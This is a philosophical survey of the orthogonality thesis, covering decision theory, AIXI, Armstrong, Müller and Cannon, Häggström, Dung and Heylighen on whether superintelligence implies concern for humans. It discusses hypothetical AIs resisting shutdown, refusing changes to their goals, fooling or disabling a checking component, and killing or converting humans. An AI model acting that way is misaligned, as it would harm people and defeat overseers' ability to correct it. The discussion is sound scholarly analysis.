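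Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, so Bostrom gives three reasons why the thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs about right and wrong can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have stronger desires that override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Or it might work so differently from humans that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires, yet still steers events toward some result. The first reason is the easiest to accept, since people often do what they believe is wrong. A separate dispute is whether there are moral truths that any intelligent being would both discover and obey.

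### Expected utility

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, makes Hume's division precise. The agent considers each action open to it, works out what might follow, and gives each possible outcome a probability and a value. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × value of the outcome)

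Intelligence makes an agent's probability estimates more accurate and lets it search through more actions. The calculation of which action is best takes the agent's values as a separate input and does not produce them.

Suppose a planner has two plans and knows exactly what each would do. Plan A yields 100 paperclips and no cures for diseases, while plan B yields 10 paperclips and 50 cures. If the planner values each paperclip at 1 and each cure at 0, plan A scores 100 and plan B scores 10, so it picks A. If it makes the same predictions but values each cure at 1 and each paperclip at 0, plan A scores 0 and plan B scores 50, so it picks B.

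A planner could also value both paperclips and cures. If a paperclip is worth 1 and a cure is worth *c*, plan B scores 10 + 50*c*, which beats the other plan's 100 only if *c* is greater than 1.8. A planner that valued a cure at 1.5 would make the same choice as one that didn't value cures at all. So a being's concern for humans would help them only if it were strong enough relative to its other desires.

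Better predictions can change an agent's choice even when its values stay fixed. Suppose the paperclip planner at first gives plan A a 5 percent chance of working and expects nothing from it if it fails. Plan A is then worth 5 and plan B is worth 10, so the planner picks B and humans get 50 cures. After more research, it learns that A has a 90 percent chance of working. Plan A is now worth 90, so the planner switches to it and humans don't get the cures. In another case, greater knowledge might benefit humans, but only because their interests happened to coincide with paperclip production.

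The expected utility formula doesn't prove that goals and intelligence are separate in real minds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory assumes that knowledge and values vary independently. It argues that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence involves values from the start. This objection is sound but limited. The formula shows that the separation is coherent and that a machine built on it would have separate goals and intelligence, but the two might not be so easy to separate in a mind with another design.

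### An agent with no desires at all

If the planner values everything at 0, every plan scores 0, including doing nothing. The planner then has no reason to choose one plan over another, however well it predicts their results. A program might pick one at random, but it would not be pursuing a goal. Hume makes the same point about people when he says that knowing what causes what can't concern us "if both the causes and effects be indifferent to us".

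A superintelligent agent must therefore have some desires, if a desire is anything that makes it prefer some outcomes to others. If it is "free of natural desires", it must have other goals. The second premise of the predator argument is incomplete because we can't infer what a being wants from its lack of parental love and friendship. If it wanted only to prove theorems, the danger would depend largely on how much land and energy it needed.

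Logic alone wouldn't give a machine a reason to remove humans or to spare them, though in a familiar kind of story a coldly logical machine concludes that humanity must be removed.

### AIXI

AIXI, an idealized agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, separates goals from intelligence as far as theory allows. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and learns about them. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes intelligence as the ability to perform well in a large range of environments, and calls AIXI the most intelligent agent by a formal version of this measure.

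AIXI starts with every hypothesis that a computer could use to predict how its surroundings will respond, and it gives more weight to the simpler ones. After each action it receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted them well. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, averaged over the hypotheses by weight. The learning and planning stay the same whatever the rewards are for, whether curing diseases or spreading them.

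*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example for agents of this type. The agent has a safe action that pays 1 point each time and a perilous one that pays 2. Each time it takes the perilous action, there is a 1/2 chance that everything ends before it collects the points. Later payments also count for less, with the first worth 1/2 of its value, the second 1/4, and so on. An agent that always plays safe expects 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while one that always takes the risk expects 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. Always playing safe has the higher expected total, so the agent can prefer it without fearing death.

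If the payments are −1 and −2 instead, the totals become −1 and −2/3, and the same calculation favors the dangerous action, because the losses stop when everything ends. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier research that found suicidal behavior in agents whose rewards were all negative. So even the wish to survive, which people might expect in any intelligent being, depends here on the rewards.

AIXI is incomputable, so no computer could run it exactly. The claim that it is the most intelligent agent is also doubtful. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of abstract computer, which determines which hypotheses count as simple. AIXI can score close to the bottom if the intelligence measure uses a different abstract computer from AIXI's. Goals can still be separated from intelligence, because rewards enter the calculation in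 the same way whichever abstract computer is chosen.

A more awkward limit is that the standard AIXI can pursue only its reward signal. If someone rewarded it for every diamond it made, it would be pursuing the reward, not the diamonds. According to Arbital, it would be hard to change AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, so that it cared about diamonds in the outside world. Wyeth and Hutter partly address this with a generalized agent that can have any continuous utility function over its whole history of actions and observations, and they prove that a best policy exists for it. But even this agent values what it does and observes, which may differ from what happens in the world.

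### Armstrong's arguments

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to defend the thesis for real machines as well, which are computable and mostly not built around an explicit utility function. He concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He then argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other final goal.

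He imagines a being like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G, that sets out to design an ordinary machine to pursue G in the real world. The being would find the best possible design, and that machine could exist even though its designer could not. This argument assumes that the best possible machine for G would be highly capable, which an opponent might doubt.

Armstrong does better when he spells out what the opponent is committed to. Anyone who denies the thesis has to name or at least believe in some goal G for which all of the following hold:

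- No efficient machine with goal G could exist in the real world.
- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
- A human society that badly wanted to design one would also fail, even with a million years and enormous knowledge of AI.
- A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G itself could not do so efficiently, and neither could any society of aliens.
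- No course of training by rewards, and no kind of evolution, could produce a highly capable agent with goal G.

The later claims all follow from the first, and he lists them to show how much it implies. Someone who uses the denial against the predator argument would have to believe all of these claims about every goal that leaves out human life, including making paperclips or proving theorems.

Armstrong thinks the claim about human societies goes against everything we know about human nature, since people under threat will work hard at almost anything. However, a society that made paperclips under threat would be making them to survive. Paperclips would be only an instrumental goal, and production would stop once the threat ended.

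His answer is to build the threat into the machine. One simple part checks for progress toward G and punishes or erases the rest of the system if there is none. The rest is an AI of roughly human ability whose overriding goal is to survive. The whole machine would then behave as though G were its final goal. The design is ingenious but perhaps unstable, since the AI would have strong reason to fool or disable the part that checks it.

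He also argues from human variety that AI builders could presumably reproduce any goal a human has ever had, at worst by copying that person's brain. He notes that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and he includes Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare unit in the Second World War, among those who did real evil. One such case is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee decency, though a few hand-picked examples can't show that the two are unrelated.

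Armstrong distinguishes two ways of denying that the thesis holds at superhuman levels of intelligence. Convergence is the claim that every superintelligence humans could build would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is the weaker claim that some large categories of goals would be out of reach. Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely, because it would require everyone with bad goals to fail to stop their AI from drifting toward better ones, however hard they tried. He repeats an online commentator who asked how well a chess computer would have to play before it started to feed the hungry. He admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker.

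Stuart Armstrong's most persuasive argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the world, such as what a certain decision would lead to. Suppose someone connected it to an AI of human ability with goal G. The lesser AI could ask what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that best served G. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with goal G, so anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must also think an Oracle is impossible. The pair might plan less well than a single mind, because the lesser AI would have to think of good questions. But the argument assumes only that accurate predictions are useful to anyone who has them, so it would work equally well with a cruel person asking the questions.

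### Which version of the thesis is true?

Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choosing might still be hard in practice. People who cite the thesis often mean something stronger: that humans could build an indifferent superintelligent agent, that this would be no harder than building a caring one, or that it is likely to happen.

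The arguments from Hume, decision theory and Armstrong make a strong case that such an agent is possible. If the number of possible minds shows that some superintelligence could want only paperclips, it might also show that one could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that the argument from numbers has this weakness, but argues that the others don't. A false belief about arithmetic would disrupt the agent's plans, so the agent would have a reason to correct it, whereas a desire for paperclips gives it no such reason because making paperclips is what it plans to do.

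The same reasoning suggests that an indifferent agent would usually stay indifferent. Arbital compares such an agent to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want people to be murdered and would foresee that he would murder them. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become kind because it would foresee that kindness would lead to fewer paperclips.

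Some environments could give an intelligent agent a reason to change its final goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) predicts that an agent would rarely, if ever, do so outside certain strategic situations, and gives the example of a being intelligent enough to read the agent's goal in its source code. Bostrom notes that if others could do this, an agent might benefit from coming to value its promises for their own sake, because others would then trust it enough to make deals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) therefore distinguishes the claim that an intelligence level and a goal are compatible in every environment from the claim that they are compatible in at least one, and offers counterexamples only to the first. A superintelligent agent might come to value fair dealing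 with humans in this way, but only if someone able to help or hinder it required this.

The claim that humans could build an agent with almost any goal has weaker support. Armstrong says that his results make this claim more likely but don't prove it. Many of his methods also assume that builders can already produce an AI of human ability and then adjust or exploit what it wants. Developers don't write goals directly into a large language model when they train it, so they may not be able to choose its goals as freely.

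Arbital also defends a strong form of the thesis, which says that the only difficulty an agent faces in pursuing a goal is the difficulty of the goal itself. If aliens offered humans a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would keep eating in the meantime. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning. This argument is convincing about how hard the goal is to pursue, but it doesn't show how hard the agent is to build. *orthogonality is expensive* summarizes an argument that full generality is too inefficient in practice, so real systems will probably trade some of their ability to serve any goal for better performance on particular tasks.

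Some goals may well be easier to build into an AI than others, but the easier ones are not necessarily good for humans. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI that counted sand than one with human-like values. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives some weight to the possibility that powerful AI systems could keep only certain goals stable, perhaps just those that concern their own sensory data. In the discussion on Arbital, he writes that if the orthogonality thesis fails, human values seem more likely to be ruled out than the goal of making paperclips. So even if the thesis is false, a superintelligent agent might not share human values.

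None of these arguments shows that an indifferent superintelligence is likely. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people go from saying it is possible to saying it is likely, partly because many of them take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In a small informal poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the confusion is real.

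The vast majority of possible goals don't suit humans, so a goal chosen at random would almost certainly be bad for us. But developers don't choose goals at random. The essay points out that nearly all developers would prefer not to wipe out the world, and that an AI might be unable to model social behavior well without acquiring some social feeling of its own.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also argues that no known case of a trained system learning the wrong goal is nearly bad enough to support predictions of catastrophe. Many of the cases involve very simple systems, such as one that collected keys and ignored chests, and the paper observes that any current language model could explain why this was a mistake. This observation proves less than it seems to, because the thesis is that an agent can understand what people wanted without wanting it too.

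In a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but called this "a flimsy reason to worry", because no creature is automatically nice. To worry, he would need to hear that AIs had a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that plausible, but only because he expected governments to build such AIs on purpose. Yudkowsky agreed that what matters is how probable the danger is, not whether it is possible.

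*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) presents the orthogonality thesis as roughly the claim that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The same idea is mildly reassuring for enhanced humans, because they need not lose the desires they already have as they become more intelligent. Bostrom thinks that an upload might keep some of the original person's motives even after enhancement made it superintelligent, although he warns that the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them.

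## Whether reasoning alone would lead to concern for humans

Even if a very intelligent being could in principle be indifferent to others, reasoning might still lead most such beings to care about them. Many people find this plausible because they expect wise beings to be kind. In a summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung repeats a supporting point from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. At most, this shows how reasoning affects people who already care about others, since these scientists started with the same inherited desires as their neighbors. The Nazis also drove many of them out of their jobs, which gave them another reason to oppose the regime.

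Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested how far people expect an AI to become more moral as it becomes more intelligent. They ran nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 participants, most of them British. In one study, 362 people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, whose intelligence rose from very low to superhuman after a scientific breakthrough. The instructions defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

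Participants rated the agent on seven-point scales before and after the change. Their ratings of its moral competence, such as how well it understood moral norms, rose by about 2.5 points for both the machine, OmegaAI, and the man, Tom. Their ratings of its moral motivation, such as how much it wanted to help others and avoid harm, rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. So they expected an agent that got better at reaching its goals to have kinder goals as well, and expected this more of OmegaAI than of Tom.

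Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous to participants in some of the studies, less dangerous in others, and made no difference in a few. Myers and Everett also directly asked another 365 people what the breakthrough would change, who expected it to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

The agents were imaginary, and an AI of very low intelligence could hardly help anyone, so some participants may have been rating ability rather than motivation. Myers and Everett also mention an earlier study by Koverola and colleagues, in which people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when a human had gained it through brain technology. This is odd, because an enhanced human, unlike a machine, would start with human desires.

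People could also be right to expect good behavior from current AI, but for the wrong reason. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If so, a developer who skipped the training could build a very capable system that doesn't behave well.

### Kant, Gewirth and Singer

Some philosophers have tried to prove that a rational agent has to respect others. Immanuel Kant based morality on reason, and Christine Korsgaard is perhaps his best modern defender on this point. Roughly, she argues that when people act for reasons, they treat their goals as worth pursuing because they, as rational agents, have chosen them. If a rational agent's choice gives a goal its worth, then other agents' goals have worth too, and anyone who ignores those goals is inconsistent.

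The American philosopher Alan Gewirth offered a similar argument in more explicit steps. Any agent needs freedom and a certain level of well-being to achieve its goals, whatever they are. It must therefore claim a right to both. Its only ground for claiming this right is that it is an agent with goals. Every other agent has the same ground, so it must grant them the same right.

The doubtful step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess player needs her queen and will try hard to keep it, but she doesn't think her opponent does wrong by taking it. Similarly, a machine that wanted only paperclips would resist anyone who tried to cut off its energy supply, but it could do so without thinking they were doing wrong.

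Allan Gibbard objected to Korsgaard by imagining a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. As Petersen points out, this Caligula seems thoroughly coherent. He could want his own suffering as much as anyone else's, so he wouldn't be making an exception for himself. Cruel goals can apparently be consistent, even though some combinations of goals are not.

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argues that human concern began with relatives and people who could return favors, and that reasoning then widened it. People defending their conduct to their group can't just say that it benefits them, because nobody else would accept this as a reason. They have to give reasons that apply to everyone. Once they are used to doing so, they find it hard to explain why those reasons should apply only to their tribe, or even only to their species. Singer compares reasoning to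 an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go.

Singer's argument plausibly explains how concern spreads among beings who already have some and who need each other's approval. A superintelligent agent that needed nobody's approval would have no need to justify its conduct, and if it began with no concern for anyone, it would have none to extend. The argument is more encouraging about enhanced humans, because a posthuman who kept parental love and a sense of fairness, but extended them only to other posthumans, might come to see this limit as arbitrary.

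### Petersen on learning what to want

Petersen offers a more detailed argument that a machine could reason its way to ethics. He starts with the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what to do. To specify the goal "maximize paperclips", a programmer would have to decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometers long counts, and whether a clip still counts when there is no paper left to hold together and nobody who wants to hold any. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal was.

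It isn't obvious how a machine could learn what to want. If it changes its goal because the goal falls short of some standard, meeting that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. But people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to prefer warmth and company to money, readers think his values have changed and he is better for it.

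Petersen suggests the standard could be coherence, meaning how well all of an agent's beliefs and desires fit together. Coherence is too formal to count as a goal in itself, but it can show that something is wrong with a goal. For example, an agent can't coherently want to make paperclips from a material it believes doesn't exist.

An agent's plans also have to be coherent over time. Petersen borrows an example from Sharon Street, who imagined the life of Hortense, a woman who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. She therefore has to arrange for thugs to drag her to the hospital, and the plan has to work even though her Tuesday self will know all of it. To avoid this sort of conflict, a coherent agent has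 to cooperate with its future selves.

Petersen then extends this cooperation to others. A program can copy itself or swap memories with another, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same individual. The goal they pass on connects the earlier programs to the later ones. A machine that sees its successors in this way should also see itself as a successor to its designers, who built it for their own purposes. To learn its goal, it would have to learn what they wanted, and they presumably wanted paperclips that somebody could use.

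Petersen thinks that the machine would find no sharp line between its designer's goals and everyone else's, because the designer's goals grew out of other people's. He thinks this holds even if the designer is a mad scientist who wants revenge on the office supply store where she used to work. The machine would end up looking for a goal that fits with the goals of all creatures, which he thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

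The argument is weakest where it moves from successors to designers. A machine has a good reason to want its successors to share its goal, because they will carry on its work, but that reason doesn't apply to adopting its designers' goals. People who learn that evolution shaped their desires by favoring reproduction don't usually feel that they ought to have more children. A machine that was unsure of its goal might treat its designers' wishes as the best evidence of what the goal was, but only if they had built it to do so. Its concern for humans would then come partly from its design. Coherence also doesn't determine which goal should change when the machine's goal conflicts with a human's, and the machine could remove the conflict by ignoring the human's goal.

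Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at only about 30 percent. His argument depends on about six claims, and 30 percent is roughly the chance that all six are true if each is 82 percent likely and independent of the others. He also concedes that the argument may not cover a goal that a programmer could specify exactly, such as making as many paperclips as possible from one alloy in one shape and size. If a goal like that could drive a superintelligence, he thinks humans would still be in serious trouble.

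### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear a superintelligent AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. They give the argument for the danger two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think the claim about control is plausible only for general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, and the orthogonality thesis only for instrumental intelligence, which is roughly intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

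Müller and Cannon think the argument fails even if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout. An agent with general intelligence could think about its goals and revise them, as humans do. An agent with purely instrumental intelligence might be like a chess program, which represents nothing beyond the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, the program would have to consider the world beyond the game, and they see no reason why it would do that without also considering whether its goal is worth pursuing.

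Müller and Cannon imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a program suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they also suppose it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

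The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that the program could consider any thought a human can. But to decide whether another goal is better than winning at Go, it needs a standard of "better", and its only standard is how many games it will win.

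Häggström compares the claim that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe the claim about the moon, because it is false. Likewise, if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", then killing all humans without affecting the number of wins isn't bad, and an intelligent program would see that.

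This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. The program thinks about electricity because electricity affects whether it wins, but thinking about whether winning matters wouldn't help it win. Some of Müller and Cannon's own examples fit this explanation. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for ways to follow his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle. But the general loses the battle in order to win the war, so her final goal hasn't changed. They also describe an adult who lets a young child win at chess. Before the game started, the adult presumably already wanted the child to have fun, and didn't have to discover this goal by reasoning.

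Müller and Cannon consider whether an AI could see that its goals are wrong but have no motivation to change them. They reply that this idea would need its own defense, and ask whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous at all. But the AI would only need to lack moral motivation, and it could still want very much to win at Go.

Humans sometimes revise goals that seem final, and Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives two possible explanations of why a machine might not. One is that the human equivalent of a machine's final goal might be a basic drive such as hunger, which nobody loses through reasoning. Someone on a hunger strike still feels hungry. The other is that training may fix an AI's goals by a process separate from its reasoning, whereas in humans the two may be connected. The second explanation seems better, because many people have changed their main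 purpose in life, and such a purpose seems closer to a final goal than hunger does. It also means that whether reasoning would lead a machine to care about humans could depend on how developers build it.

Häggström admits his reply is partly circular, because it assumes an agent can have a stable final goal. If there were moral truths that motivated anyone who learned them, "better" would have a meaning that didn't depend on the program's goal, and the program might abandon Go.

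### Are there moral truths, and would a superintelligence find them?

For reasoning alone to make a superintelligent agent safe for humans, four conditions would have to hold.

1. Some moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants.
2. A superintelligent agent would discover them.
3. Believing them would move it to act on them.
4. Acting on them would protect humans.

Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths, which is roughly the first condition on the list. Dung reports that in a large 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 percent of the respondents who specialized in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 percent accepted or leaned towards its denial. A poll can't settle the question, but it would be rash to assume that realism is false. Kantians such as Korsgaard may not need realism in its usual form, because they derive moral requirements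 from what it is to be an agent.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will voluntarily adopt the objective values, whatever its designers want. This follows only if "genuine moral agent" means an agent that acts on the moral truths it finds. In that case, the important question is whether a superintelligence would be such an agent.

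*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) more cautiously suggests that an AI with a developed ability to reflect could agree with humans on some moral judgments. It cites research in which people from different cultures reach similar moral conclusions when they have the same evidence and ways of reasoning. It adds that such agreement wouldn't prove the judgments true, because either side could be badly mistaken. The prediction covers only the time before AI far surpasses humans in moral capacities, so it offers little reassurance about superintelligence.

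Many people on both sides of the debate accept that a superintelligence could be very good at moral reasoning. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. Dung agrees that it might write excellent ethics papers, and adds that this has always been compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

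Finding moral truths might differ from finding truths in physics. An agent that is wrong about physics can discover its mistake when a bridge it designed collapses, but it is less clear what would go wrong for an agent that was wrong about morality, especially if it was powerful enough to ignore complaints. It would almost certainly know what humans believe about right and wrong, since this would help it predict their behavior, and it would know that they disagree. But it might have no reason to work out which of them are correct. Häggström thinks it is an open question how often a superintelligent agent would reflect on its final goals.

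Reflection could also make an AI less safe. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions that advanced AI might learn moral facts by reasoning, but warns that an AI able to ask how it got its goals and whether it endorses them may be much harder to align and control. If its makers had given it some concern for humans, it might come to see that concern as something they put there for their own benefit.

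### Would believing the truth be enough?

Moral internalism is the view that judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists hold that a person can sincerely make such a judgment without being motivated at all. If internalism is false, moral realism by itself would not protect humans, because a superintelligence could know every moral truth without being motivated by any of them. Häggström imagines the Go program learning that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments. It could accept this and kill them anyway, because its goal concerns Go.

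In the same survey, 41 percent of the specialists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45 percent towards externalism. If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both realism and internalism. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely to be externalists.

Dung's most interesting argument grants strong internalism, the view that no one can sincerely make a moral judgment without being motivated by it. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, people who understand moral talk but are completely unmoved by it. An amoralist might even be a professor of ethics. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist, but they say that when she calls an act wrong, she isn't making a real moral judgment, perhaps because she means only that other people call it wrong.

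The same would apply to a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this. It implies only that the superintelligence wasn't sincerely judging that killing was wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

A moral realist could reply that a superintelligence would know all the important truths, so it would have to make genuine moral judgments, and these would motivate it. But strong internalists hold that the amoralist, who is unmoved by morality, lacks something tied to motivation, and Dung argues that greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily supply it. If a judgment has to motivate in order to count as moral, then all moral judgments motivate, but it is less certain that a superintelligence would make any. This seems to be the main obstacle to deriving concern for humans from reasoning alone.

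Many internalists defend a weaker view, on which moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal, practically rational, or something similar. A machine might well not be psychologically normal. An enhanced human whose mind still worked in the ordinary human way would be normal in this sense, so moral argument could motivate such a person even if it did not motivate a machine. Many internalists also accept that other desires can outweigh moral motivation.

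Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests a connection that doesn't rely on the definition of moral judgment. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, so that removing moral sensitivity from a very intelligent machine would damage its intelligence too. Dung answers that understanding morality doesn't entail caring about it. That is a good reply if Railton means only understanding, but responding to someone's pain could also include wanting it to stop. In that case, whether a mind can learn to respond to evidence without learning to respond to moral considerations is an empirical question about how learning works.

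Dung thinks current methods give some evidence against such a connection, because developers can use reinforcement learning to train a capable system on almost any reward, even a video game score. He leaves open whether this would hold for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need. If only certain rewards could produce those abilities, the goals of superintelligences might vary less than the orthogonality thesis suggests. Häggström points out that if an AI's goals converged on a limited set, developers would have to find out which of those goals were good for humans and start the AI near one of them.

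An agent could also act on moral truths, whether or not internalism is true, if its makers gave it the final goal of doing whatever is right. It would then look for moral truths because it needed them to achieve that goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a very intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, it had never simply been a paperclip maximizer. Its goal must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. The machine would have found the worthier aim by reasoning, but would have adopted it only because of how its makers had designed it.

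Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways that intelligence might lead an agent to treat humans well: it might find doing so useful, have a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely to arise in a highly intelligent AI without deliberate design and the right preconditions.

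### Would moral truths protect humans?

A superintelligence that discovered moral truths and acted on them could still be bad for humans, depending on what those truths were. If Kant was right, it would have to respect humans as rational agents. If Singer was right, it would have to give human interests the same weight as the similar interests of other animals, and it might stop humans from doing many things they now do to animals. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, although they don't endorse this view and note that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

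Häggström discusses an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever produces the most pleasure and the least suffering. A superintelligence that acted on this morality would have strong reason to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are almost certainly not that arrangement, so the superintelligence would take them apart along with everything else.

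Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI would convert nearly all of the accessible universe and leave the Milky Way, only one galaxy in about a hundred billion, to humans and other animals. But Häggström points out that humans could insist on this only if moral truth didn't compel the AI, because an AI that always did what was best would convert the Milky Way too.

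## Whether intelligence can work without human feelings

Reasoning alone may not make a machine care about humans, but a machine may need something like feelings to reason well. For example, a woman who walks into an unfamiliar kitchen notices the smell of gas and ignores the number of tiles on the wall, without first working out which matters. If every intelligent mind depends on reactions like hers, and those reactions bring concern for other people, then a superintelligent agent could not be indifferent to human life.

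The systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence always depends on values of some kind. He says decision theory is wrong to treat knowledge and values as independent, and he supports this by explaining why living things value anything and why a thinker without values would make no progress.

### How values narrow the options

Heylighen starts from the difference between living and nonliving things. A river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself, but a thirsty animal may travel a long way to find water. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts, which biologists call autopoiesis, and it dies if it stops. Some things therefore help it survive and others threaten it, and Heylighen thinks value began with this distinction. Even a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer.

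An animal that could learn about poison only by eating it would probably not live long. Evolution has given animals inner reactions that rule out many bad choices in advance, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry. Heylighen uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for these reactions, because they rule out some choices that natural selection would otherwise eliminate by killing the animal. Later selectors build on earlier ones. Pain makes a walker pull back from a thorn bush, and imagining that pain lets the walker avoid the bush altogether. Human selectors also include hunger, attachment, learned beliefs and social norms. Heylighen argues that the body does not combine all of these into a single score, as the expected utility formula would require.

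Selectors also determine which options an animal considers in the first place. Without them, according to Heylighen, an agent would face the frame problem, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might turn out to be relevant. (Logicians first used the name for a narrower puzzle, about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.)

He illustrates the problem with two counts. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the game can go in 30⁶⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. If a language model writes a 500-word answer and picks each word from a vocabulary of 10,000, the number of possible answers is

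10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

Nearly all of these possible answers are gibberish, but a machine that had to score every one before choosing would never reply. Faster computers wouldn't help much. A computer that checked one answer per second would have to double its speed more than 6,600 times before it could check them all in a second.

On this account, a mind without any values would never finish calculating. This agrees with the point that a planner who values everything at zero has no reason to choose anything, but it adds that even a planner with a clear final goal needs many smaller preferences to decide what to think about next.

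### What language models learn along with facts

Heylighen explains that language models manage to finish their answers because, at each step, they pick one of the more likely next words given the whole conversation so far, rather than searching through all the possibilities. A model learns what is likely from an enormous amount of human writing. People's values influenced what they wrote, so the model absorbs those values along with the facts. After the words "Killing innocent people is", it will probably continue with something like "morally wrong", and almost never with "a type of motor sport". Further training on human feedback makes the model more likely to give answers that people find acceptable.

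Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these systems. He imagines asking one to design a factory that makes as many paperclips as possible. He argues that even if it had information on how to turn living tissue into paperclips, it would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. He allows an exception if the model's training data included the commentaries on Bostrom's paperclip example.

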